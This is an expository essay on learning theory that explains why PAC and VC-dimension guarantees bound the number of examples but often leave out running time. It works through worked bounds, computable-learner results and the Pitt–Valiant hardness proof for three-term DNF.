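# Statistical and computational efficiency in learning theory, and why guarantees often leave out running time

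## What a learning guarantee promises

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of prediction from examples. A learner receives cases with known answers, such as medical scans with a doctor's diagnosis for each, and produces a rule for answering new cases. A method is statistically efficient if it needs few examples and computationally efficient if it runs quickly. A problem can allow one kind of efficiency without the other. For example, a few thousand examples may contain enough information to identify a good rule, even though nobody knows how to find that rule in a realistic amount of time. The field's best-known theorems cover the number of examples needed but not the computing time.

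The mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis laid the statistical foundations of learning theory around 1970. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a model of learning that also limits running time. Most of the terms below come from work in the 1980s that combined the two approaches.

### Examples, rules and errors

*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) starts with an everyday example. A learner has a list of randomly chosen men that gives each man's weight and height and says whether he is of "medium build". Men of medium build weigh between 150 and 185 pounds and are between 5'4" and 6'0" tall, but the learner does not know these limits. It has to guess them from the list well enough to classify the next man correctly most of the time.

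In general, an unknown probability distribution D produces pairs (x, y), where x describes a case and y is its label, 0 or 1. The learner receives m pairs drawn independently from D. It also has a *hypothesis class* H, the set of candidate rules. In the medium-build example, H contains every upright rectangle in the plane of weights and heights. The *true error* L(h) of a rule h is the probability that h mislabels a fresh draw from D. Because D is unknown, the learner cannot compute L(h), but it can compute the *training error*, the fraction of the m examples that h mislabels. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) chooses a rule in H with the smallest training error.

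A *PAC guarantee* (for "probably approximately correct") links the two errors. Given a tolerated error ε and a tolerated chance of failure δ, it guarantees that, whatever D is, m examples are enough for the learner to output a rule with error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The smallest m that works is the *sample complexity*. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains that the definition needs both tolerances because very rare cases may never appear among the examples, so the rule cannot be expected to be exactly right, and because an unlucky draw may be so unrepresentative that the learner goes badly wrong. The new cases must also come from the same D as the examples, so an animal that has learned on the savannah which plants are good to eat has no such guarantee in a rain forest.

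The definition has two versions. In *realisable* learning, some rule in H is perfect, as with the rectangle for medium build. *Agnostic* learning drops that assumption, and the learner only has to come within ε of the best rule in H. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of classifying medical images with a class of neural networks that share a fixed architecture. A detailed scan may well determine whether an abnormality is present, but the correct labelling can be too complicated for any network in the class.

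### The proof for a finite class

Suppose that H contains a finite number |H| of rules, one of which is perfect. Call a rule *bad* if its true error exceeds ε. A bad rule may happen to get every training example right, in which case the learner cannot tell it from a good one.

A bad rule fixed before looking at any data gets a single random example right with probability less than 1 − ε. Because the examples are independent, it gets all m of them right with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).

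That calculation does not yet cover the learner's choice, because the learner picks its rule after seeing the examples and might pick precisely the bad rule that got lucky. The remedy is to control all the bad rules at once with the *union bound*: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. There are at most |H| bad rules. The probability that any of them gets all m examples right is therefore at most

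|H| · e^(−εm),

and this is at most δ as soon as

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

So with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H that fits all the examples has error at most ε, including the one the learner outputs. This completes the proof.

The assumption about computing is in the next-to-last sentence, which takes for granted that the learner has already found a rule that fits the examples. Everything before it is a fact about the class and the random draw, and would hold if no learner existed. Blumer and colleagues give the same proof, where this step rests on the words "since A produces consistent hypotheses in C". Here A is the learner, C is the class and "consistent" means making no mistake on the examples. The argument does not depend on how A finds its hypothesis.

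### Three hundred bits

Suppose H contains all the rules that can be written in exactly 300 bits in some fixed code. There are 2^300 of them, so ln|H| is about 207.9. For 95% accuracy with 99% confidence, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, which makes ln(1/δ) about 4.6. Adding the two logarithms gives about 212.5, and dividing by ε gives 4,251 examples. Greater confidence requires few additional examples, since lowering δ to one in a million raises the number only to 4,436.

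The obvious way to find a rule that fits is to try every candidate. There are about 2 × 10^90 of them, and a machine that tested a billion billion every second would need some 6 × 10^64 years. One more bit of description doubles the search time but adds only about 14 examples to the bound, because the bound depends on |H| only through its logarithm. Servedio points out that brute-force search can learn even the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits from polynomially many examples, but that fitting rules "may be hard to come by".

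Some huge classes, however, do not require a huge search. Consider rules about 189 yes-or-no attributes that have the form of a conjunction, such as "attribute 3 is present and attribute 17 is absent". Each attribute can appear in the rule as present, appear as absent, or not appear, which makes 3^189 rules, or about 1.5 × 10^90. The class is nearly as large as the 300-bit one, and the bound is nearly the same, 4,245 examples. A simple elimination method starts with the conjunction of all 378 possible conditions, goes through the positive examples, and strikes out every condition that some positive example violates. The remaining conjunction fits all the examples, and finding it takes a single pass over the data. Running time depends on whether the class has structure that an algorithm can exploit, which |H| does not measure.

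### When no rule is perfect

In agnostic learning the learner can no longer discard a rule for making a mistake. It has to estimate error rates and compare them, which takes more data. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves the finite-class version with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent 0-or-1 outcomes strays from its expected value. For one fixed rule, the training error differs from the true error by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−mε²/2). The union bound over H multiplies this by |H|, and the result is at most δ once

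m ≥ (2/ε²) · (ln(2|H|) + ln(1/δ)).

With that many examples, all the training errors are probably within ε/2 of the true errors at the same time. When they are, ERM picks a rule whose true error is within ε of the best rule's, because its training error is no higher than the best rule's and each of those two training errors is off by at most ε/2.

For the 300-bit class, this bound requires about 170,600 examples instead of 4,251. The factor 1/ε² replaces 1/ε because it takes fewer examples to catch a bad rule making one mistake than to measure its error rate precisely enough to rank it. The proof again assumes that someone has carried out the minimisation.

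### The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension

Neither bound applies to the rectangles for medium build, because their sides can lie anywhere, which makes H infinite. But on any particular list of men, most rectangles are interchangeable with others that pick out the same men. Vapnik and Chervonenkis saw that one can count the patterns of labels a class produces on a finite set of points, instead of counting the rules in the class.

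A class *shatters* a set of points if its rules can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s on that set. The *VC dimension* of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if there is no largest. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2 because they can pick out any subset of two points, but no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. Upright rectangles in the plane have VC dimension 4. They shatter four points arranged in a diamond, but among any five points at least one lies in the smallest box around the others, so no rectangle can contain the others without it. Half-spaces in n dimensions, the rules that cut space with a flat boundary, have VC dimension n + 1. For a finite class, the VC dimension is at most log₂|H|, so it is at most 300 in the example above. The VC dimension need not match the number of adjustable parameters. Zhao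 mentions the rules that label a number x by the sign of sin(ax), which have one parameter, a, and infinite VC dimension.

Blumer and colleagues proved that this number governs learning in the PAC sense. Leaving aside trivial classes and a mild technical condition, a class has a learner with a guarantee valid for every distribution if and only if its VC dimension d is finite. In the realisable case, any learner that outputs a fitting rule from the class succeeds with

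max( (4/ε) · log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) · log₂(13/ε) )

examples. No learner of any kind can do with fewer than a number that also grows in proportion to d. The sharper lower bound of Ehrenfeucht et al., in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, is a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, which leaves a gap of only a logarithmic factor.

A finite d is enough because of the Sauer–Shelah lemma, which limits how many labellings a class can produce on a set of points. A hundred points have 2^100 possible labellings, about 10^30, but a class of VC dimension 4 can produce at most 4,087,976 of them. The number of labellings can double with each new point up to the VC dimension, but beyond it the growth is only polynomial, so a union bound over labellings can replace the earlier union bound over rules.

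General theorems like this are loose. For the rectangles, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 as before, the formula gives 5,135 examples. Blumer and colleagues also analyse the obvious method, drawing the smallest box around the positive examples. This box lies inside the true rectangle, so it errs only in the margin between them. The proof uses a strip along each inner side of the true rectangle, just wide enough to have probability ε/4. Once every strip contains an example, the margin has probability at most ε. A union bound over the four strips then shows that (4/ε) · ln(4/δ) examples suffice, which here is 480. The method is also fast, because it needs only the largest and smallest weight and height among the positive examples.

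Later work has closed most of the remaining statistical gaps. According to Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, the optimal sample complexity, up to constant factors, is (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realisable case and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case, and ERM achieves the agnostic rate. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, settled the cases in between, where the best rule in the class has a small but nonzero error. Their bound has a constant of 7 × 10^8. Their construction also shows how much computation can be assumed to be available in such a proof. Given n points, it takes the cube whose corners are all 2^n labellings of those points, lists every way of assigning directions to the cube's edges, and selects the first suitable one.

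Ben-David and colleagues, as is common in the field, define a "PAC learning algorithm" as a function that takes a list of examples and a new case and returns a label. The function has to satisfy a measurability condition, but it doesn't have to be computable.

### The open question of 1989 and some terms from computing

Blumer and colleagues acknowledged the omission. To show that a learner A that finds a fitting rule always exists, they order the rules in the class and take the first one that fits, remarking that at this point they are "not concerned with the computability of A". Later they turn to fast algorithms, and in the closing section they write that there may be "interesting general trade-offs", not yet discovered, between the number of examples and the effort of computing a fitting hypothesis. They add that such matters are important if the theory is to find useful applications.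 *The Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, a review by Yaser Abu-Mostafa from the same year (1989), similarly distinguishes whether the examples contain enough information to generalise from whether the function can be constructed from them quickly.

Work on the second question draws on complexity theory, where an algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of its input length, such as n² or n³. Trying all n-bit rules takes 2^n steps, which is not polynomial. The class *P* consists of the yes-or-no problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve, and *NP* consists of those where a "yes" has a proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026).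 Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all of them. Searching for a rule that fits a set of examples is similar. Each candidate is quick to test if the rule itself is quick to evaluate, but there are too many candidates to test them all quickly. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but the question was still open in December 2026.

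A *reduction* is a fast procedure that turns every instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that a fast algorithm for the second would also solve the first. A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it. An example from Blumer and colleagues shows that a class can be learnable in polynomial time even when one way of choosing a rule is NP-hard. Suppose the true rule is a union of several rectangles. Finding the smallest number of rectangles that covers all the positive examples and no negative ones is NP-hard. But a greedy method that keeps adding the rectangle with the most uncovered positive examples ends up with only slightly more rectangles than necessary, and a somewhat larger sample makes up for the excess.

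Learners work from random examples and may flip coins, so hardness results about them often refer to *randomised polynomial time* (RP). A problem is in RP if a fast coin-flipping algorithm never returns a wrong "yes" and finds a true "yes" at least half the time. Repeated runs make the chance of a miss arbitrarily small. If RP equalled NP, ERM would run in polynomial time for almost all commonly studied classes. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) credits this observation to Leonard Pitt and Valiant. Until someone proves that RP and NP differ, any claim that such a class is hard to learn from few examples must therefore rest on an unproved assumption.

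Those assumptions vary in strength. A problem is hard in the *worst case* if every fast algorithm fails on some instances, which may be rare and contrived. NP-hardness is evidence of worst-case hardness, and Fortnow notes that P ≠ NP could hold even if solvers and neural networks work well on the problems people care about. *Average-case* hardness means that fast algorithms fail on typical instances drawn from a specified distribution. Cryptography needs this stronger kind, because a code that is hard to break only for a few unusual keys leaves most users unprotected. Learning problems are similar because their examples are drawn at random, and for that reason Blanc and colleagues describe basing the hardness of learning on worst-case assumptions as a long-standing difficulty.

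## The reasons for leaving running time out

In 1989, Blumer and colleagues set computability aside for part of one proof. Many later authors leave computation out of the definition of learning itself, and there are five reasons to do so. First, researchers in statistics and computer science inherited different questions. Second, lower bounds on the number of examples can be proved without relying on unproved assumptions. Third, a single combinatorial number determines which classes are learnable. Fourth, theorists can study the error due to scarce data separately from the error due to imperfect optimisation. Fifth, worst-case hardness may have little to do with practice.

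### Two traditions and one name

In 1971, Vapnik and Chervonenkis asked when the observed frequencies of many events approach their true probabilities together. Their question was about data and did not involve computation. In the theory that grew from their work, a learner can be any function, computable or not, as Akbari and Harrison-Trainor point out in *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes* (2024).

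Valiant started from the theory of computation. In *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), his first condition for calling a class learnable is that some algorithm finds a good rule in time polynomial in the desired accuracy, the size of the rule and the number of variables.

Valiant's model also differs from today's PAC model in ways unrelated to running time. The learner sees only positive examples, can pick any case and ask whether it is positive, and must output a rule that never accepts a negative case. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026), in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, worked out which classes are learnable under these conditions. The definition they name after Valiant allows polynomially many examples and questions but does not limit running time.

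The term "PAC learning" comes from the computational tradition, but it now often refers to the statistical definition. The standard textbook, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), notes that Valiant's definition limits running time, but uses the term even when it ignores running time, "for expository reasons". Chapter 8 covers running time and introduces Valiant's full model. Zhao's 2026 text on deep learning likewise requires an algorithm that uses a certain number of examples, but puts no limit on its steps.

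This history explains the custom but does not justify it, and the division is fading. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) write in *High-Dimensional Statistics* that classical statistical theory was mainly about what the data allow. Yet their review, by twelve researchers mostly in statistics and biostatistics, puts trade-offs between computation and statistics first among its four topics.

### Lower bounds that need no assumption

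A lower bound on the number of examples needed holds for every learner, however much computing it has. Suppose a class shatters 2m equally likely points, and each point's label is chosen by a coin flip. Because the class shatters the points, it contains a rule that labels them all correctly, whatever the coin flips. A learner with m examples has seen at most half the points. The labels of the others are independent of everything it has seen, so it gets each of them wrong with probability one half, no matter how much it computes. Its expected error is therefore at least 1/4 on average over the coin flips, and so at least 1/4 for some fixed labelling. Since the error never exceeds 1, an average of at least 1/4 means that it is 1/8 or more with probability at least 1/7.

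Running time is different because the examples may determine a good rule that is still hard to find. To prove that finding it takes a long time, researchers would have to rule out every fast algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. Maleki and colleagues describe two substitutes for such a proof. Researchers either show that a fast learner would also solve another problem they believe to be hard, or prove a lower bound for only a restricted family of algorithms. The second method can mislead, because algorithms that see only averages over the data sometimes need far more examples than a known fast method outside that family.

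Nearly all lower bounds on time depend on unproven assumptions, so a theorist who wants unconditional results has reason to prefer bounds on the number of examples. But this doesn't justify leaving running time out of positive guarantees, because an upper bound on time needs no such assumption, only an algorithm and a count of its steps. Valiant gave upper bounds for three classes of logical formulas, including formulas that require several conditions at once, where any one of a limited number of alternatives satisfies each condition.

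A conditional result is not necessarily weak evidence. Anyone who sends an encrypted message relies on an unproved assumption about what computers cannot do quickly.

### One number for every machine

The VC dimension depends only on which labellings a class can produce. It stays the same if someone renames the points, writes the rules in another notation or uses a faster computer. Running time in seconds depends on the machine, so computer scientists measure how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. In learning, it is unclear what counts as the size of the input. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010), in *The computational complexity of learning*, reject the obvious candidate, the number of training examples, because extra examples should never make a task harder, since the learner can discard them.

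Polynomial-time learning also has no known counterpart of the VC dimension. Servedio surveys which functions efficient algorithms can learn, and the answers are given separately for each class, some as algorithms and others as conditional hardness results.

The statistical characterisation by Blumer and colleagues, however, requires a technical condition. *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (2026) shows why with a class of VC dimension 1 and a learner that has no PAC guarantee, even though it always outputs a rule from the class that fits the training data.

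The characterisation also depends on how the data are supplied. Hanneke and colleagues consider the class that contains the rule "every case is positive" and, for each case x, the rule "every case except x is positive". No rule in this class labels two cases negative, so its VC dimension is 1 and PAC learning is easy, but the class is unlearnable in Valiant's original model. With d yes-or-no attributes there are 2^d cases, and a polynomial number of questions will almost surely miss the one exception. A rule that covers nearly all the positive cases will then probably accept the exception too, and the model forbids accepting negative cases. A class is learnable in this model exactly when a polynomial number of well-chosen questions can always certify a set of positive examples, so that every rule consistent with the answers must accept all of them.

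Finally, Matthias Caro proved in *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) that, for certain computable families of classes, no algorithm can determine for every class in the family whether its VC dimension is finite. *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (Sterkenburg, 2022) recounts one of Caro's examples, a class whose VC dimension is finite if and only if the standard axioms of set theory are consistent. If the axioms are consistent, they cannot prove that the class is learnable.

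These cases are unusual, and the VC dimension of a class like rectangles is easy to find. For ordinary classes the characterisation deserves its reputation, but it does not cover running time.

### Statistical and optimisation error

The third argument is that a theorist can deal with the data and leave the optimisation to someone else. The proof adds one term to the earlier argument for ERM. Suppose every rule's training error is within ε/2 of its true error, and the learner finds a rule h whose training error exceeds the smallest possible by at most η. Write L for true error, L_S for training error and h* for the best rule in the class. Then

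L(h) ≤ L_S(h) + ε/2 ≤ L_S(h*) + η + ε/2 ≤ L(h*) + η + ε.

The statistical error ε and the optimisation error η add together, so a statistician can reduce ε without knowing how to reduce η. Some theorems treat the minimisation as a single call to an assumed optimiser. Others add a third term for the limits of the hypothesis class and balance all three under a fixed budget.

The inequality is correct but useful only if η is small, and for a hard class there may be no known way to make it small in reasonable time. Maleki and colleagues point out that gradient-based methods can get stuck near poor solutions even when the data suffice for the best possible recovery, and that noise in the optimisation sometimes improves performance. The inequality doesn't capture this benefit because it treats every failure to minimise as extra error. When the optimiser's imperfections help select a rule that predicts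 well, studying the two errors separately misses part of the explanation.

### Hard instances and typical ones

NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, so people whose models train well have some reason to disregard it.

This argument also counts against the statistical half of the theory. A PAC guarantee has to hold for every distribution, and the lower bound of 1/8 above relies on a labelling chosen to be as bad as possible. Someone who dismisses hardness results because real problems are not chosen to be as hard as possible should dismiss lower bounds on the number of examples for the same reason.

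Some hardness results are about typical instances. Valiant's 1984 argument starts from an encryption scheme that turns messages into code with a function E_k, where k is a secret key. Suppose an attacker who sees the code for polynomially many messages of their choice still cannot work out a program that approximates E_k. The messages and their codes are labelled examples, so E_k is not learnable, even though anyone with the key can compute it quickly. This hardness holds for typical keys, because an encryption scheme is usable only if typical keys are secure.

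However, practical learning tasks do not usually involve imitating a cipher. If a function is hard to learn for a random key, a class containing it is hard to learn in general, but medical scans or sentences may not resemble the hard members of that class. This gives some support to leaving running time out, though it is a reason to look for better assumptions about data rather than to treat running time as unimportant.

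### Solomonoff induction

A theory that ignores computing completely can promise a great deal. In a near-extreme example, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David consider the class of all predictors that someone could write in C++. A learner can handle this class by minimising the training error plus a penalty that grows with the length of the program. The number of examples it needs then depends on the length of the best program. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David remark that their book could seemingly end there, since the class probably contains everything one could hope to learn in practice. As with the 300-bit rules, the obstacle is the search, because there are 2^1000 candidate programs of just 1,000 bits.

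Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, also has no limit on length. A predictor receives a sequence of bits one at a time and assigns a probability to the next by a weighted vote of all programs for some fixed universal computer, where a program of n bits has weight 2^(−n). Let M(x) be the total weight of the programs whose output begins with the string x. The predicted probability that a 0 follows x, written M(0|x), is M(x0)/M(x).

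Suppose the bits really come from a source μ, which can be any probability distribution that a program can compute, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. Then the total expected squared error, over an endless sequence, satisfies

Σ E[(M(0|x) − μ(0|x))²] ≤ K · ln 2 / 2,

where the sum runs over all predictions, x is the string seen before each one, and the bound leaves out a constant that depends on the choice of computer. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) has K · ln 2 without the half, because there the sum counts the errors for both possible next bits. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Solomonoff published the first such estimate 14 years after his original proposal, and it is the key result justifying the method for long sequences of low complexity.

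The proof resembles the one for finite classes. M includes the program for μ, so M(x) is at least 2^(−K) · μ(x) for every string x. The logarithm of μ(x)/M(x) therefore never exceeds K · ln 2, however long the sequence gets. The expected value of this logarithm is a sum with one term for each prediction. By Pinsker's inequality, from information theory, each term is at least twice the expected squared error of that prediction, so the total expected squared error is at most (K · ln 2)/2.

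For K = 1,000 the bound is about 347. A prediction that is off by 0.1 or more contributes at least 0.01, so the expected number of such predictions is at most about 34,700, even if the sequence never ends. If the source has no randomness, the predictor makes at most 1,000 wrong guesses. Each wrong guess at least halves M, the weight of the sequence so far, because the true bit had at most half of that weight, and M can never fall below 2^(−1000).

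No program can make these predictions, but *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes how one can approximate M(x). It runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^(−n) to a running total whenever a program of length n outputs x. The total rises towards M(x), but no one can ever tell how close it is, because a program that is still running may yet output x.

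A diagonal argument shows that no program can compute M. Suppose one did. Another program could then use it to generate an infinite sequence by computing, at each step, which bit M makes more likely and writing down the other one. This second program has some length K, so M can mispredict at most K bits of the sequence. But M mispredicts every bit by construction, which is a contradiction.

For any computable predictor, the same construction gives a computable sequence on which the predictor is always wrong. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) discusses an approximation that cuts off the search after a fixed time. A machine can run this approximation, but because it is computable, the guarantee no longer holds for every computable source. Solomonoff knew that his predictor was uncomputable and wrote in 1997 that it could still serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for induction. That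 is a fair defence of an ideal to compare real methods with, but the bound of 347 then holds for the ideal and not for any actual learner.

### Learners that must be algorithms

Requiring the learner to be an algorithm, without limiting its running time, is a middle position between Solomonoff's incomputable predictor and Valiant's polynomial-time learner. The motivation for studying this requirement came from set theory. In 2019 Shai Ben-David and four co-authors described a learning problem whose learnability can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms. According to Sterkenburg, they attributed this to defining learnability by the existence of a learning function instead of a learning algorithm. In *On Learnability with Computable Learners*, Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2020) then required both the learner and the rules it outputs to be computable, and found that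 a finite VC dimension no longer guarantees learnability.

In one of their counterexamples, Akbari and Harrison-Trainor number all the proofs and all the formulas of arithmetic. For each pair in which proof i proves formula j, the class contains a rule that labels the numbers 2i and 2j + 1 as 1 and all other numbers as 0. No rule has more than two positive points, so the VC dimension is at most 2.

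A proper learner must output a rule from the class. Suppose it is given only copies of the number 2j + 1 with label 1. Some rule in the class fits these examples if and only if formula j has a proof, and the learner must output a fitting rule when there is one. The label that its rule gives to 2j + 1 therefore shows whether formula j is provable, which no algorithm can decide for all formulas.

The result depends on two conditions, the first being that learning is agnostic. If some rule is guaranteed to fit, the learner can go through the proofs one by one until it finds a fitting rule. Kattermann and Krapp (2025), in *Recursively Enumerably Representable Classes and Computable Versions of the Fundamental Theorem*, credit Agarwal and colleagues with the general theorem that if an algorithm can list the rules in a class, a finite VC dimension is enough for computable learning in the realisable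 case. If no algorithm can list them, a class with finite VC dimension may not be computably learnable even in the realisable case. The 2020 paper gives an example built on the halting problem, the question of which programs eventually stop.

The second condition is that the learner is proper. An improper learner can output any rule with at most two positive points without checking whether a proof exists. Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Open Problem*, therefore asked whether there is a computable class of finite VC dimension that no computable learner can learn, even an improper one.

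Sterkenburg found that one does. In his class, rule s gives label 1 to the number x if program x, run on its own number, stops within s steps. As s grows, each rule gives label 1 to every number the previous one did, so the VC dimension is 1. If a computable agnostic learner existed, then by a computable version of the coin-flip argument above, one could calculate, for any sufficiently long list of numbers, a labelling that no rule in the class produces. But a theorem of computability theory allows programs to refer to their own numbers, so one can write a list of programs that each calculate this labelling for the list's numbers and stop exactly if their own label is 1. For large enough s, rule s then produces this labelling, which is a contradiction.

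Later work has largely determined which classes have computable learners. Delle Rose, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Find a witness or shatter*, proved that a class has a computable agnostic learner, possibly improper, if and only if its *effective* VC dimension is finite. The effective VC dimension is the smallest k for which an algorithm can take any k + 1 points and find a labelling that the class cannot produce. Kattermann and Krapp showed that it can take any value from the ordinary VC dimension up to infinity, even in classes whose members an algorithm can list. Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2025), in *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning*, extended the characterisation to any finite number of labels.

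Requiring a learner to be computable can increase the number of examples it needs, which complicates studying statistics and computation separately. Delle Rose and colleagues constructed a class that has computable proper learners, but every such learner needs a number of examples that no computable function of the desired accuracy can bound. Without the computability requirement, ERM would learn the same class from a number of examples polynomial in 1/ε. Soloveichik (2008), in *Statistical Learning of Arbitrary Computable Classifiers*, had found a related effect for the class of all computable rules. A learning algorithm can determine when it has seen enough examples, but no bound on their number holds for all distributions. He attributes the lack of such a bound entirely to the requirement that the learner be computable.

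This is probably of little concern to anyone who uses the ordinary theory. Akbari and Harrison-Trainor observe that the counterexamples depend on arbitrary choices, such as which formula of arithmetic is number 5. They call a class natural, roughly, if a statement about it stays true or stays false when every computer in the statement gains access to the same powerful black box. They prove that PAC learnability implies computable learnability for natural classes whose rules an algorithm can list. They also find natural classes without such a list for which the implication fails, but concede that nobody is likely to want to learn them.

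A finite class of computable rules always has a computable learner, since the learner can try every rule. Even trying all 2^1000 programs of 1,000 bits is computable if every program is guaranteed to halt, though it would take far too long to run. In practice, therefore, the problem with leaving computation out of the theory is mostly that a computable learner may be too slow to use.

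## How running time is written into the definition of learning

Valiant's 1984 definition of learning limits running time, so it excludes learners that are computable but too slow. With probability at least 1 − 1/h, the learner must output a rule that misses at most a fraction 1/h of the positive cases, in time polynomial in h, the number of variables and the size of the rule to be learned. The parameter h sets both accuracy and confidence. Later definitions replace it with separate tolerances, ε and δ, and also allow the rule to accept some negative cases.

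### The definition

The modern version starts with a sequence of hypothesis classes H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on, where the rules in H_n apply to cases with n attributes. An algorithm learns the sequence efficiently if there is a polynomial p such that the following holds for every n, every distribution D, every target rule f in H_n, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1. Given random examples from D with labels from f,

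- the algorithm stops within p(n, 1/ε, 1/δ, size(f)) steps,
- with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule h that it outputs has error at most ε, and
- h labels any new case within p(n, 1/ε, 1/δ, size(f)) steps.

Reading an example takes at least one step, so the time limit also keeps the number of examples polynomial.

The definition needs a sequence of classes because "polynomial" describes how time grows, and for a single finite class even exhaustive search takes a fixed number of steps. Garivier (2019), in *Machine Learning 7*, gives an example with upright boxes in n dimensions and imperfect labels. The best box can be found by trying every set of 2n training points as its boundary. With 1,000 examples in the plane, there are about 4 × 10^10 sets of four points, which is feasible. In ten dimensions, there are about 3 × 10^41 sets of twenty. The method's running time is polynomial in the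 number of examples for each fixed n, but finding the best box is NP-hard when n can grow.

The size of f is usually the number of symbols in the shortest formula for it, so the learner gets more time for a target that takes longer to write down. The allowance for 1/δ is larger than necessary. Servedio explains that one can run a learner that succeeds only occasionally many times and use fresh examples to pick a good result, and that the number of runs grows only with log(1/δ).

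### Why predictions must be fast too

Without the time limit on h, a learner could postpone its search until it has to make a prediction. For the class of 300-bit rules, where 4,251 examples were enough, the learner could copy those examples into a program that, for each new case, goes through all 2^300 rules in a fixed order and applies the first one that fits the examples. Writing this program takes almost no time, and the PAC guarantee still holds because the program computes the same function as the rule that a search during training would have found. But a single prediction could take as long as that whole search.

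Blanc and colleagues point out that this trick would make every class efficiently learnable. The limit on prediction time rules it out but still allows a learner to store its examples. A nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new case the label of the most similar stored one, meets the limit because comparing the new case with each stored one is quick.

The condition also makes some classes unlearnable simply because their rules are too slow to evaluate. According to Blanc and colleagues, Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that no class strictly larger than the polynomial-size circuits is efficiently learnable. Most research therefore concerns classes in which a good, fast rule exists and the difficulty is finding it.

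### Proper and improper learners

The definition above does not require h to belong to H_n, so it allows improper learners as well as proper ones, whereas Valiant's 1984 definition allowed only proper ones. *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (Pitt and Valiant, 1988) made the distinction explicit by defining what it means for a class F to be learnable by a class G, where the target comes from F and the output from G. Enlarging F makes the task harder, because the learner must handle more targets, and enlarging G makes it easier. In proper learning F and G are the same class, so enlarging it can make learning harder or easier.

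The standard example is the *three-term DNF formula* (DNF stands for disjunctive normal form), which is an OR of three ANDs. A clinic might refer every patient who has a fever and a rash, or has chest pain and no previous diagnosis, or is over 80 and confused. With n yes-or-no attributes there are at most 3^n choices for each AND, and so at most 3^(3n) formulas. For n = 100, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound for finite classes is

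(300 · ln 3 + ln 100) / 0.05 ≈ 6,684 examples.

An exhaustive search would test about 10^143 formulas. A cleverer search might test far fewer, but Pitt and Valiant proved that no proper learner runs in polynomial time unless RP = NP.

### Colouring a graph with a proper learner

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that join some pairs of them. A 3-colouring gives each vertex one of three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Deciding whether a graph has a 3-colouring is NP-hard. Pitt and Valiant used a more general colouring problem so that they could also cover formulas with only two terms, but they noted that ordinary graph colouring is enough for three or more terms.

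Suppose a graph has four vertices, with an edge between every pair except 1 and 4. One colouring makes vertices 1 and 4 red, vertex 2 green and vertex 3 blue. The reduction turns the graph into labelled strings of four bits, x₁x₂x₃x₄. Each vertex gives a positive example with a single 0 in that vertex's position: 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110. Each edge gives a negative example with 0s in the positions of its two ends: 0011, 0101, 1001, 1010 and 1100.

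To get a formula from the colouring, write one AND for each colour, containing the variables of all the vertices that do *not* have that colour:

(x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₁ AND x₃ AND x₄) OR (x₁ AND x₂ AND x₄).

This formula labels all nine strings correctly, and the same construction works for any coloured graph. The positive string for a vertex has its only 0 at that vertex, and the AND for the vertex's colour leaves that variable out, so that AND accepts the string. The negative string for an edge has 0s at the edge's two endpoints, which have different colours. No AND leaves out both variables, so every AND rejects the string.

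Conversely, any three-term formula that fits the examples gives a colouring. Number the three ANDs and give each vertex the number of the first AND that accepts its positive string. Suppose an edge joined two vertices i and j with the same number. The AND with that number accepts a string with x_i = 0 and another with x_i = 1, so it cannot depend on x_i, and likewise it cannot depend on x_j. It must then also accept the string with 0s in both positions. But that string is the negative example for the edge, which contradicts the assumption that the formula fits.

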